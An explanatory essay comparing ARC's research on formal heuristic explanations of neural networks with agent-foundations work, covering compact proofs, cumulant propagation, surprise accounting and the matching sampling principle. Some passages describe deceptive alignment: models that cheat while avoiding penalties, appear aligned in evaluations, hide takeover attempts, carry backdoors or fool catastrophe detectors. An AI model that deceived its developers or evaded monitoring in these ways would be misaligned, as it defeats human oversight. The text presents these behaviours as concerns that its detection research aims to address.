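# Whether formalizing heuristic explanations of neural networks is easier than building a theory of agency

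## Which two research programs are being compared, and what would make one easier?

AI alignment is research on making AI systems do what the people who build and use them intend. Most of it is experimental. Researchers train a model, test it, and adjust the training. Two small programs in the field are mathematical. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, wants a formal way to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, and algorithms that find such explanations automatically. Agent foundations researchers, whose field developed at another nonprofit, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), want a mathematical theory of how idealized agents should model the world, make decisions, and trust their successors.

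Neither program is close to finished. Some people think ARC is working on the narrower, more tractable problem. Others think its problem is just as open, or is easier only because it leaves something out. Weighing these views requires knowing what each program is for. Both grew out of the same worry about neural networks.

### Why good behavior in tests may not carry over

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. The input, such as a piece of text, enters as a list of numbers. Each layer of the network multiplies those numbers by weights, adds up the products, applies a simple rule (such as replacing every negative total with zero), and passes the result to the next layer. The largest models have trillions of weights. Training sets them automatically, starting from random values. It repeatedly runs the network on examples, scores the output with a loss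 function (a formula whose value is high when the output is bad), and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the score. This procedure is called gradient descent.

What matters here is which inputs enter the score. Write f(x; w) for the output of a network with weights w on input x, and D for the collection of situations that come up in training. Training tries to make this quantity small:

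L(w) = the average of loss(f(x; w)) over inputs x drawn from D

If two sets of weights produce the same outputs on everything in D but different outputs elsewhere, L is the same for both. Which one training produces then depends on other things, such as the starting point, the architecture, and what is simpler for that kind of network to compute. Tests have the same limitation, because they too cover only inputs that somebody could write down in advance.

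The gap between how a network behaves in training and how it behaves afterward is often mundane, as when a network trained on daytime photographs fails at night. Alignment researchers worry about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training because it has other goals and expects good behavior to serve them. Such a model would pass its tests for the same reason it behaved well in training, so researchers would learn little about it from more tests of the same kind.

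Paul Christiano, who founded ARC, describes two ways training could produce a model that deceives its developers (*Returning to ARC*, 2026). In the first, developers penalize a reward-seeking model for cheating, and it may learn to avoid the penalty while continuing to cheat. A sufficiently capable model would then have a reason to stop people from noticing at all. In the second, a model drifts during training into some ambitious long-term goal. If it wants developers to deploy it widely, it will look aligned in every evaluation, and further training will reinforce the drift. *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) gives some evidence for the milder form of the problem, reporting that models penalized for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. Whether this grows into the severe form is a guess. Christiano guesses there is a 20 to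 30 percent chance that existing methods "break down" before AI is broadly superhuman, meaning that developers could no longer get competitive work out of a system without it taking over.

Some researchers are less worried. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* disputes their optimism but reports it fairly. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he thinks current strategies will be enough, and David Dalrymple, of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent. If they are right, both mathematical programs address an unlikely danger, which would make them less valuable but would not settle which is easier.

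### What ARC wants to produce

Christiano describes the plan in three steps: find mechanistic explanations for what a powerful network does in training, use them to predict how it will behave in new situations, and put those predictions into a better loss function. The last step would fix the weakness in L described above. The new loss would depend on the network's estimated behavior in situations that nobody can stage in a laboratory, so two networks that match on D could get different scores.

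In this plan, an "explanation" is a formal object that describes structure in the network's calculation. A program (a hypothetical "heuristic estimator") takes the explanation and a question and returns a number, so no human needs to understand the explanation. The plan is modeled on how mathematicians and physicists already reason. To find how often a whole number near a billion is prime, someone can test a large sample, or can reason that the density of primes near N is about 1 divided by the natural logarithm of N, which for a billion gives roughly one in 21. For neural networks, only sampling is available. Christiano's example is a language model solving randomly generated math problems. People can measure its success rate by running it, but they can't derive that rate from the weights.

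In the discussion under his post, Christiano described how better estimates of this kind might expose a deceptive model. His example was a chess-playing network that, in certain positions, decides not to play well. The explanation would never include the fact that the network isn't trying, but the estimated probability that it wins should be lower in those positions, because the explanation has to capture the mechanism by which the network loses. The same approach might also work for estimating the probability that something would look horribly wrong if people investigated an incident, which should rise sharply when a model begins a takeover attempt. He called the approach "still far from bulletproof" and conceded that it fails if the takeover would survive the investigation.

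The difficulty he conceded is close to the one ARC began with. Christiano founded ARC in 2021, according to EA Forum's *Alignment Research Center* entry, and that year it published a report on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows. Suppose a network guards a diamond in a vault that people watch through a camera. If a thief puts a photograph in front of the lens, the people will be fooled, but the network's internal numbers may still contain the information that the diamond is gone. Training the network on questions whose answers people can check won't reliably get that information out, because a network that answers truthfully and one that predicts what the watchers would believe give the same answers to all of them. Alignment Research Center's *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* says that ARC has dropped most of the approaches in that report.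 ARC kept the idea that a formal explanation of why the camera normally shows a diamond would make it possible to notice when it was showing one for some other reason. It set out the problem of defining such explanations in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* and linked it to the diamond problem in blog posts in late 2022. An older summary, Alignment Research Center's *ARC's Theoretical Alignment Research*, gives the purpose as identifying when a novel input may lead to anomalous behavior. ARC's current site describes the immediate task as "outperforming random sampling" at understanding a network's outputs, and still refers readers to the 2021 report for the broader agenda. Over five years, the working target has become much more definite, but it has also moved some way from getting a model to tell people what it knows.

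### What agent foundations wants to produce

Work on a theory of agency aims to produce definitions and theorems that apply to agents whatever they are made of. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, a survey of the field, explains the reasoning as a sequence of steps. Researchers would first understand rigorously what optimizers and agents are and what it means for them to be aligned. They would then find out which kinds of aligned system are impossible and what the possible ones require. Eventually, they would use this knowledge to design systems that stay safe when they reflect on themselves.

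The argument for starting with a theory of agency is roughly this. A very capable AI may modify itself or build its successors, so whatever makes it safe has to survive changes that nobody has tested. Showing that a property survives requires stating it for the later systems as well as the present one, and that takes a general account of agents. The standard mathematical account puts the agent outside its environment, like a player in front of a screen, but a real AI is part of the world it reasons about and smaller than that world (this is called embedded agency). So the property cannot yet be stated for the systems that matter, and work on making it hold is premature.

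Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, made the case as a fable in *The Rocket Alignment Problem* (2018), which is listed near the top of the *Agent Foundations* page on LessWrong, the forum where much of this work is published. People want to send a rocket to the Moon but have no calculus and no theory of gravity. The sensible characters study how to fire a cannonball so that it circles an airless, perfectly round Earth forever. They know that nobody will fly to the Moon on a cannonball, but they argue that people who can't answer even this idealized question don't yet understand what steering a rocket involves, and that better engines won't help. The fable illustrates the kind of confusion Yudkowsky had in mind, but it can't show that AI is in the same state, and a critic could reply that engineers have built plenty of working things before anyone had the theory.

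Some neighboring agendas share the aim but start from different places. The *Shallow review* describes Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda as an attempt to build a mathematical theory that covers both humans and the AIs we would want, and specifies what it means for two such agents to be aligned. John Wentworth and David Lorell work on natural abstractions, a theory of which concepts different minds come to share. They hope to find those concepts inside an AI and point its search at human values. This would require looking inside a trained network, so the plan is closer to ARC's work than its label suggests.

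### Who works on them

MIRI made agent foundations its main research focus in 2013, but no longer houses that work. In its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI announced that public communication and policy were now its top priority, because it had grown pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time. In June MIRI (2024) said that the agent foundations team, including Scott Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month to continue independently. Abram Demski wrote more bluntly in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (abramdemski, 2024) that MIRI had "eliminated" the team. One reader of MIRI's announcement wondered what a pause in AI development would be for if nobody funded the research meant to fill it. MIRI's decision is evidence of how much time it thought was left, and only indirect evidence of how difficult the mathematics is.

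Research in the field continued without its institution. The *Shallow review* lists Demski, Sam Eisenstat and Alex Altair among those active in 2025. Iliad's *Announcing: Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU* invited applications for a five-day conference in March 2026, the third in its series, with about 35 places and topics ranging from decision theory to causality. Iliad expected 150 to 200 people at its broader conference on mathematical alignment that August. Matt Dellago has announced AIXI Labs, a safety group built around AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power.

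The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is also small. It lists five full-time researchers: Christiano, Jacob Hilton, Victor Lecomte, Wilson Wu and Mike Winer. Christiano returned as executive director in 2026 and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and the research group Timaeus launched another nonprofit, Resolution, in June 2026. It names both heuristic arguments and agent foundations among the areas it is excited about, and wants 40 to 80 staff within two years.

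### Five senses of "easier"

When someone calls one of these problems easier than the other, they could mean any of the following.

1. Researchers can state the goal precisely, so that a stranger could check whether a proposed solution meets it.
2. Researchers can solve small cases and check the answers.
3. Partial results exist: theorems or measurements that would stand even if the program as a whole failed.
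4. No known barrier stands in the way, such as a proof that the goal is impossible or would need an absurd amount of computation.
5. A solution would lead directly to safer AI, with few further discoveries needed in between.

In mathematics, a problem can be easy to state precisely and still be very hard to solve. The Collatz conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. A child can follow this, and computers have confirmed it for every starting number up to about 10^20, but nobody has proved it for all numbers. The question of whether P equals NP (roughly, whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve) is just as precise, and mathematicians have proved that several families of argument cannot settle it. With computability, by contrast,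 most of the difficulty was in finding the definition. Before the 1930s, there was no agreed definition of a procedure that a person could carry out mechanically. Alan Turing supplied one in 1936, and in the same paper he used it to prove that no such procedure can decide every question of formal logic.

Proponents of agent foundations are betting that their problems are like Turing's. They would expect to have less precise goals than the heuristic explanations program until quite late, and would not take this as a sign of failure. But from outside, a field that is about to find the right definition can look much like one that never will. Resolution's founders, who are sympathetic to theory, say that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics.

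A goal must be stated exactly before anyone can prove it impossible. A research program with a precise goal may therefore seem to have met more obstacles than a rival with a vague one, only because its goal is open to refutation. Christiano counts this openness in ARC's favor. He calls its bet specific and falsifiable, and thinks that if it fails, there is a good chance of finding out within six to twelve months.

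Partial results are an imperfect measure of difficulty because they also depend on effort. The *Shallow review* estimates that between one and ten full-time researchers work on heuristic explanations, and gives the same range for the part of agent foundations concerned with agents that build successors. It estimates 50 to 100 for sparse coding, a popular way of looking for human-readable features inside networks. Researchers have worked on agent foundations for longer than on ARC's program, so a longer list of theorems would not by itself show that its problem is easier. Having few results from so few researchers is also weak evidence that a problem is hard.

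The tension between small solvable cases and direct usefulness matters most to the dispute. Researchers can nearly always make a problem more tractable by shrinking it. Estimating the average output of a small network on random inputs is a well-defined task with a checkable answer, but such networks are not the ones that raise safety concerns. Similarly, a theorem about an idealized agent with unlimited computing power can be exact and still leave open what follows for any trained system. Both programs face the question of whether extending results from the simplified case to real systems is itself part of the problem, and critics charge ARC in particular with leaving the hard part for that step.

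A large payoff does not make a problem tractable. Christiano is convinced that success would be "transformative for alignment," but he gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' labor obsolete. In BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*, he said the work could become useful at some point but would probably not fundamentally change people's ability to control AI. Resolution's founders are no more optimistic about theory in general. They write that none of the existing nonprofits working on it has yet affected how deep learning works at the frontier.

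## What is a formal heuristic explanation?

ARC's plan requires explanations that a program can read and use. Formal proofs are close to this, because a computer can check a proof without anyone understanding it. A proof that a network never does some harmful thing would also be more useful than any estimate of how often it does. An obvious first approach is therefore to prove things about networks directly.

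### Why ARC does not rely on proof

If a network has finitely many possible inputs, running it on all of them proves exactly how accurate it is. But this proof is impossibly long for anything but a toy network. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to find shorter proofs by working out how a network operates and using that knowledge to skip most of the checking.

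They trained 151 copies of a very small transformer (the kind of network behind today's language models) to name the largest of four whole numbers, each between 0 and 63. Its single layer weights the four numbers and passes on a blend of them. In the trained copies, each number got about 3.4 times the weight of the number one below it, so the largest dominated the blend and the network roughly copied it to the output. The copies were right 99.92 percent of the time on average.

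The researchers used this understanding to build 102 proof strategies. Each is a program that reads the weights and returns a lower bound on the network's true accuracy. Three of them show the pattern.

| Proof strategy | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | about 2^47 | 99.92% |
| Split the network into its separate pathways | about 2^25 | 95.31% |
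| Use more of the known mechanism | about 2^21 | 70.2% |

The pathway proof takes about four million times less computation than checking every input, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points weaker. Cutting the computation by another factor of sixteen weakens the guarantee by 25 more points. Some equally short proofs guaranteed almost nothing.

The networks are the same in every row. The guarantees get weaker because a proof has to allow for everything the explanation leaves out. The weights contain many small leftover terms with no apparent pattern. These terms hardly affect the answer in practice, but a proof has to cover the worst case, where they combine in the most damaging way. Gross and colleagues call them "compounding structureless errors" and regard them as a key challenge for the approach.

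Understanding the network better does help. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to grade explanations found by other means, since a precise explanation permits a tight bound and a simple one permits a short proof. In a follow-up study on networks that learned operations from group theory, a more detailed explanation gave a tighter bound for a proof of the same length. But people had to write all these proofs by hand, for one small network and one task at a time.

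*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) sets out a way to automate the writing. It starts from a crosscoder, a tool that redescribes the activity in all of a network's layers as combinations of one shared set of features. If a layer can stretch a difference between two inputs by at most a factor K, the error in this description obeys

error after the layer ≤ K × (error before the layer) + new error in this layer

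If K is 2, an error at the start of a ten-layer network could be about a thousand times larger by the end, even if it actually fades away. Much of the new error comes from several features acting on the same neuron at once. In a small story-writing model with 33 million parameters, the strongest feature accounted for only 30 percent of the feature activity at a typical neuron. Adding a penalty to the crosscoder's training raised this to 80 percent but made the description about 20 percent less accurate. The method now gives meaningful bounds for some single layers, but the bounds for the whole model are still vacuous, meaning they would be true of any network.

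ARC supported the work on compact proofs and drew two lessons from it in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*. The first is that shorter proofs do seem to explain more. The second is that provable guarantees for large networks are "unworkable as a long-term goal," because much of what makes a network behave predictably is an absence of structure, which is very hard to prove. For example, people expect one in ten digits of π to be a zero because nothing about π seems to favor any digit, but nobody has been able to prove it.

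ARC's alternative is to assume by default that no further structure exists, and to revise the estimate if someone points some out. Gabriel Wu, then visiting ARC, wrote such an explanation for the same largest-of-four network. It roughly follows the 95 percent proof but approximates the leftover terms instead of bounding them. Its estimates are much closer to the network's true accuracy, but they carry no guarantee. Erik Jenner, who had no part in ARC's work, describes such arguments as a middle way (Jenner (2022), in *ARC paper*). A machine could check them, as it can check proofs, but they would not have to reach certainty and so might be much easier to find.

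### The presumption of independence

The rule behind "no further structure" is short. Write E[X] for the average value of X. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, propose that anyone who knows E[X] and E[Y], and knows nothing about how X and Y are related, should estimate

E[XY] = E[X] × E[Y]

The mathematician Terence Tao had already described this idea in a 2012 blog post, and number theorists use it often.

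Suppose a, b and c are independent random bits, each 0 or 1 with equal chance. Let X be 1 when a and b are both 1, and 0 otherwise. Let Y be 1 when a and c are both 1, and 0 otherwise. X and Y each average 1/4, so the default estimate for the average of XY, which treats X and Y as independent, is 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. The true average is 1/8, because XY is 1 only when all three bits are 1. A better heuristic argument takes into account that a appears in both definitions. When a is 0, X and Y are both 0. When a is 1, which happens half the time, X equals b and Y equals c, so XY averages 1/4. Overall, XY averages 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8. The difference between the two estimates, 1/8 − 1/16 = 1/16, is the covariance of X and Y, which measures how much they rise and fall together. The better argument still presumes independence, but only of b and c, which are in fact independent.

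The presumption of independence is harder to check in number theory. Twin primes are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. The density of primes near N is about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm, so if "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, there would be about N/(ln N)² twin pairs below N. For N = 1,000,000 this gives 5,239 pairs. The true count is 8,169, so the estimate is too low by more than a third.

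The first estimate is too low partly because it ignores a correlation. Every prime above 2 is odd, so if x is prime then x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Divisibility by 3 lowers that chance. A prime x above 3 leaves a remainder of 1 or 2 when divided by 3, and if the remainder is 1 then x + 2 is a multiple of 3. So x + 2 is not a multiple of 3 only half the time, compared with two thirds of the time for an ordinary number, and this multiplies the estimate by 3/4. The factor for 5 is 15/16, the factor for 7 is 35/36, and the product of all the factors is about 1.32, which raises the estimate to 6,917. Most of the remaining error comes from using the density of primes at N throughout, when smaller numbers are more often prime. Using the density at each x instead gives about 8,248, which is within 1 percent of the true count.

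This is much more than anyone can prove, since mathematicians have not even shown that there are infinitely many twin primes. But the same reasoning can fail completely. It also predicts thousands of pairs x and x + 1 below a million that are both prime, when the only such pair is 2 and 3, because one of any two neighboring numbers is even. Other mistakes are harder to spot. Christiano and colleagues apply the method to Fermat's Last Theorem, and for the equation a³ + b³ = c³ it predicts that positive whole-number solutions exist with probability 1, though only a few of moderate size. In fact, no solutions exist. A formula turns any solution into a larger one, and analysis shows that every large solution must arise from smaller ones in this way. So if there are no small solutions, there are none at all, and the estimated probability drops from 1 to 0.

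So a probability of this kind covers only the chance that unrelated quantities happen to line up, not the possibility that somebody will notice a relation later. Christiano and colleagues still think the method is powerful. After sampling from Wikipedia's list of 105 unsolved problems in number theory, they guessed that they could find a convincing argument of this type for more than three quarters of them. They warn against taking the figure too seriously, because without a formal definition nobody can tell how often one could argue just as convincingly for something false.

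### What the estimator should do

A mathematician uses judgment to decide when to presume independence and when to stop. ARC wants a program, called a heuristic estimator, that does this by rule. The idea is modeled on a proof checker, which takes a statement and a supposed proof and reports whether the proof works. A heuristic estimator takes a mathematical quantity Y and an argument π, and returns an estimate of Y, written G(Y | π). *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) uses G to stand for "guesser." The estimator would combine the arguments it was given and, like a proof checker, would not search for its own.

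The running example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. With no arguments, each of the 20 digits could be anything from 0 to 9, with an average of 4.5, so the estimate should be 90. An argument that works out the sixth digit of √101, which is 5, should change the estimate to 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. Given all 20 calculations, the estimate should be the exact answer, 78.

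For less obvious cases the 2022 paper lists six properties that a reasonable estimator ought to have:

- The estimate of a fixed number is that number.
- Estimates are linear, so G(aX + bY | π) = a·G(X | π) + b·G(Y | π).
- The estimator respects proofs. Anyone who can prove that X is at least 0 can supply an argument that keeps the estimate of X at or above 0, whatever other arguments there are.
- Irrelevant arguments change nothing.
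- Repeating or reordering arguments changes nothing.
- If the arguments give no reason to think that X and Y are related, the estimate of XY is the product of the two estimates.

Two of these, the one about irrelevant arguments and the presumption of independence, are informal, because nobody has defined "irrelevant" or "no reason to think." The others are exact, but they are harder to satisfy together than they look. For example, an estimator that uses only proofs of upper and lower bounds, and always outputs the midpoint of the best bounds so far, respects proofs. But if A and B are two complicated quantities, each either 0 or 1, about which nobody can prove anything more, it gives 1/2 for each of AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B). These four products always add up to 1, but their estimates add up to 2, so the estimator is not linear.

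Jenner compares this with logical induction, a method from agent foundations that learns from experience which kinds of reasoning are reliable. A logical inductor would not change its estimate when given the twin prime argument, but it might come to rely on such arguments after many of them had succeeded.

### Passing averages through a layer

Christiano and colleagues' best attempt at an estimator in 2022 was cumulant propagation, which works through a calculation one step at a time, updating a summary of how the intermediate values are distributed when the inputs are random. Versions of the method differ in how much the summary contains.

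Suppose X and Y from the three-bit example feed into one layer of a network, which adds them to get S = X + Y and then cubes S. Real networks use other functions here, but cubing keeps the arithmetic exact. The aim is to estimate the average of S³.

Mean propagation carries only averages. X and Y average 1/4 each, so S averages 1/2, and the estimate for S³ is 1/8.

Covariance propagation also carries variances, which measure spread, and covariances. X and Y each have variance 3/16, and their covariance is 1/16, so S has variance 3/16 + 3/16 + 2 × 1/16 = 1/2. Statistics supplies a formula for the average of a cube. If S has mean m, variance v and third cumulant k, then

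E[S³] = m³ + 3mv + k

The third cumulant k measures how lopsided the distribution is. It is 0 for a bell curve, and covariance propagation sets it to 0 here too, which gives 1/8 + 3/4 = 7/8. The actual value of k is 3/8, so an estimator that also tracks third cumulants gets the correct answer, 1/8 + 3/4 + 3/8 = 5/4.

Cumulants continue the series that begins with the mean and the covariance. The third cumulant of three variables is what remains of E[XYZ] after subtracting everything that their averages and covariances account for:

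κ(X, Y, Z) = E[XYZ] − E[X]E[Y]E[Z] − Cov(X,Y)E[Z] − Cov(X,Z)E[Y] − Cov(Y,Z)E[X]

The third cumulant can be large even when every covariance is zero. For example, if two bits are random and a third is 1 only when the first two differ, any two of the three are independent. But all three can never be 1 at once, which would happen one time in eight if they were all independent, so the third cumulant is −1/8. Presuming that an unknown cumulant is zero therefore extends the presumption of independence from pairs to larger groups.

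The method also gives π a concrete meaning. Carrying every covariance among n quantities takes about n² steps, and the cost climbs steeply for higher cumulants. So π can be a list of the ones worth carrying, and the estimator sets all the others to zero. If the list leaves out the covariance between X and Y, the covariance estimate for S³ falls from 7/8 to 11/16. For a network, an explanation of this kind would be a very long list of which internal quantities move together. (ARC has since refined the method for networks with random weights.)

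Leaving items off the list can also produce an impossible estimate. Suppose U, V and W each have mean 0 and variance 1. V has a covariance of 0.9 with both U and W, and the list leaves out the covariance between U and W. The estimated average of (U − 2V + W)² is 6 − 3.6 − 3.6 = −1.2, although a square can't be negative. The error comes from treating U and W as uncorrelated when each is strongly correlated with V. A better default for their covariance is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which raises the estimate to 0.42.

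This repair is computationally feasible for covariances. The same problem occurs with higher cumulants, but Christiano and colleagues knew of no repair for those that did not make the calculation exponentially slower. Rounding negative estimates up to zero does not help either, because it discards information and can break linearity. Cumulant propagation has all the properties on the list except respect for proofs, so it fails in the opposite way to the midpoint estimator. In 2022 its inventors knew of no estimator with all six properties.

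### Letting in good arguments and keeping out bad ones

Even an estimator with all six properties might be a poor one. What Christiano and colleagues most want is an estimator that accepts the arguments mathematicians find convincing and can't be talked out of them. Take an informal argument that some quantity X is about μ, such as the argument for the number of twin primes. It should be possible to write that argument in formal language, as π, so that

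G(X | Π) ≈ μ for every collection of arguments Π that contains π

"Every collection" includes collections put together to mislead. They have no definition of a spurious argument, so they use this part of the condition in its place. They reason that an argument that drastically changed the expected number of twin primes would be a major discovery in number theory, so an argument that appears to do so is almost certainly spurious.

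An estimator could meet the condition for any fixed set of examples by storing the answers, so they planned to keep a private set of test problems. They also suggested a simpler problem, which was to estimate how often a circuit of AND, OR and similar gates outputs 1 on random inputs. Even for this problem, they could not write down an estimator that handled the arguments they found convincing.

Their discussion of the primes shows how spurious arguments arise. A popular shortcut, due to the mathematician Harald Cramér, treats the primes as a random set that contains each number x with probability 1/ln x. This model needs corrections, such as accounting for the fact that primes above 2 are odd. But if arguers may add any true property of the primes and treat everything else as random, they can reach any conclusion.

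Selectively chosen arguments can make an estimate worse even when each one is sound. Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1, and we want to estimate their sum. With no information, the estimate is 0. A proof that A is +1 raises it to 1, but if B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so a valid proof has made the estimate worse. Someone who chose which terms to reveal could do this deliberately and repeatedly. Debate between two arguers doesn't prevent it. In one of the paper's examples, the terms of an infinite sum are +2 a third of the time and −1 otherwise, multiplied by factors that shrink slowly. The sum is finite, but each argument reveals one term, and the arguer for a high answer always has a +2 to show, so the estimate grows without limit.

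Christiano and colleagues thought that only badly behaved quantities like this one were vulnerable to cherry-picking. If it worked on quantities in general, they said, their goal would be impossible and the whole project would be in question. In 2022, the program had some requirements that an outsider could check, such as linearity, but its central requirement still depended on what mathematicians would find surprising.

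### An estimator should not be able to predict its own errors

In the 2024 paper, Christiano, Hilton and their coauthors tried to make the specification tighter. They start from the familiar principle that a forecaster who expects tomorrow's evidence to raise her estimate should raise it today. Likewise, they argue, a heuristic estimator should not be able to predict the direction of its own errors.

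The obvious way to write this down is to apply the estimator to its own output. If Π′ is part of a larger collection of arguments Π, then

G( G(Y | Π) | Π′ ) = G(Y | Π′)

They call this iterated estimation. In the square root example, an estimator that knows only the digit of √101 has an estimate of 90.5, so it should expect its estimate after learning the digit of √102 to be 90.5 on average. The new estimate will actually be 90, because that digit is 4, but the estimator can't infer this from the argument about √101. A more elaborate property, error orthogonality, requires the estimator to see no correlation between its error on one quantity and its estimates of any others. If there were such a correlation, it could improve its estimate of the first quantity by adding a multiple of one of the others.

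Both properties are appealing, but neither helps much in finding an estimator. A programmer could satisfy iterated estimation by treating every expression of the form G(Y | Π) as a special case, without improving the estimates. If G is a complicated algorithm, working out what G should estimate about itself is even harder.

So the researchers tried replacing the outer G with a real average. They chose a distribution of problems and required the estimator's errors to average to zero over it and to be uncorrelated with certain simple predictors. This is an ordinary statistical condition that anyone can test, but they had difficulty applying it to both of the problems they tried.

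One task was to estimate the average product of several correlated bell-curve variables. They proved that computing an accurate linear estimator (one that adds up multiples of the predictors) is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to any puzzle whose solutions are quick to check. They conjecture that no accurate estimator of any form is practical to compute. Approximately accurate estimates are possible under certain assumptions, but whether they are possible in general is unknown.

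The other problem was estimating the permanent of a matrix, which is a sum of products like the determinant but without the minus signs. Linear regression on three simple predictors gives an accurate estimator, but its estimate is sometimes negative for a matrix whose entries are all positive, even though the permanent of such a matrix must be positive. A more natural formula avoids this but isn't accurate. In its summary, ARC says that these results led it to reject accuracy as the right definition, and that how to formalize the principle is an open question.

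This seems like limited progress. ARC had an idea precise enough to test, and found that it failed. Two years after the first paper, though, ARC still had neither an estimator nor an agreed list of the properties one should satisfy.

### Measuring how much an explanation explains

An estimate can be accurate without explaining anything. Taken literally, the 2022 definition of a heuristic estimator allows a program that runs a circuit on a thousand random inputs and reports the average. Christiano and colleagues want to exclude this kind of sampling. It gives evidence that something in the circuit makes it output 1 but doesn't reveal what, and it would work just as well on a circuit scrambled to hide how it works. They want estimators that derive their estimates by working forward from the circuit's definition, but they admit that they can't formally define the difference. Banning randomness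 wouldn't exclude sampling, because a program could use a fixed list of random-looking inputs and get the same information.

Surprise accounting comes at the problem from another side, by giving each explanation a score. ARC measures surprise in bits, where one bit is the surprise of a fair coin landing the way someone called it:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

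The explanation's own surprise counts how often something in it worked out for no apparent reason. The remaining surprise measures how unlikely the behavior still looks given the explanation. These correspond to the length of a proof and the looseness of its bound, but the two surprises share a unit, so they can be combined into a single number to determine which of two explanations is better.

ARC's example is a circuit with 8 inputs that outputs TRUE on all 256 possible input patterns. With no explanation, each TRUE is as surprising as a fair coin landing heads, which is 1 bit, so the total surprise is 256 bits.

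Somebody then notices that the last gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE three quarters of the time on random inputs. This observation adds 1 bit, since the gate might have been an AND, and leaves 256 × log₂(1/0.75), or about 106.25 bits. The total falls to about 107.25 bits.

The circuit also has two halves that feed into that OR gate, and the NOT gates in one half are related in a regular way to those in the other. Describing this pattern takes 15 more bits. By itself, the pattern shows only that the two halves are slightly more likely to disagree than agree, which raises the chance of TRUE to about 78 percent. The total hardly changes, to 107.17 bits.

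But wherever one half has an AND gate, the other has an OR gate. Stating this takes another 7 bits, for a total of 23. The explanation is then complete, because one half is the exact negation of the other, and either a statement or its negation must be true.

In this case the best explanation is also a proof, but for a circuit that scrambles its inputs well enough, the best available explanation might be that the output looks random. If a network has memorized a list of facts, the list itself may score best as an explanation of its answers, unless a shorter explanation of how the network generalizes leaves less surprise overall.

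The first term is the weak point. Counting the OR gate as 1 bit assumes that AND and OR were equally likely to begin with. That is reasonable here because ARC built half of the circuit by choosing gates at random, but a trained network's weights aren't chosen that way. In 2022, Christiano and colleagues sketched a similar score that used the length of the argument as a rough stand-in for its surprise, and said they did not know how to measure the surprise properly. In a later post, ARC suggests comparing the total with the amount of optimization that went into producing the behavior. If the two match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. That every surprising behavior has an explanation is a further assumption, related to what ARC calls the no-coincidence principle.

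A score of this kind matters to ARC because a computer can try to improve it. ARC's rough plan is to start with a generic explanation that has many adjustable numbers, perhaps a statistical model of the network's internal activity, and to adjust those numbers by gradient descent to reduce the total surprise. ARC expects to have to do this while the network itself is training. Training creates the network's structure, possibly including a hidden backdoor, and fitting the explanation only afterward might miss that structure.

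## What does it mean to beat sampling, and where has it been done?

Until 2025, ARC had no standard for deciding when a heuristic estimator was good enough. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) sets the goal of estimating a network's average behavior at least as accurately as random sampling does with the same amount of computation. In 2022, ARC had tried to rule sampling out because it explains nothing. But sampling is a practical benchmark because anyone can check, by experiment or by proof, whether a method does at least as well.

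### Why the comparison matters for safety

Suppose developers build a "catastrophe detector," a program that reads a model's output and returns 1 if the output is catastrophic and 0 if it isn't. They search for the kinds of input on which the detector most often returns 1, and train the model to make that happen less often. ARC sees two main problems with this scheme. A model smarter than the detector may fool it. And even with a perfect detector, the developers need to know how often it would return 1, which they can't estimate by sampling if catastrophes are very rare. The 2025 goal addresses only the second problem.

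Understanding the detector and the model could help a great deal here. Suppose someone works out that the detector returns 1 only when three separate conditions hold, that each holds for one input in a million, and that the three are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then

10^-6 × 10^-6 × 10^-6 = 10^-18

Sampling would take about 10^18 runs to find one case. Estimating the three conditions separately takes about a million runs each, or three million in total.

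This estimate depends on the three conditions being independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher. ARC doesn't expect real networks to divide so neatly, and says the structure it needs to describe will be far more complicated.

### The matching sampling principle

If you run a program on N random inputs and average the outputs, the expected squared error is Var/N, where Var is the variance of a single output. ARC writes N as 1/ε², so the expected squared error is ε² × Var. A smaller ε gives a more accurate estimate but requires more runs.

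The matching sampling principle (MSP) is ARC's conjecture that an estimator with a good explanation can do as well. In a first draft, it goes as follows. For every architecture M (a type of network, or any other program with adjustable settings) there is an estimator G. For every choice of weights θ there is an explanation π, no longer than a constant multiple of the length of θ, such that for every ε above 0:

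1. G runs in time O((1/ε²) × Time(M)), meaning at most a constant multiple of the time that 1/ε² runs of M would take.
2. (G(θ, π, ε) − E[M(x)])² ≤ ε² × Var[M(x)], where x is a random input.
3. G is mechanistic.

The draft has a loophole. Since π can be any short string, it can contain the number E[M(x)], and G can output that number. This meets the time limit and the error bound without describing any structure.

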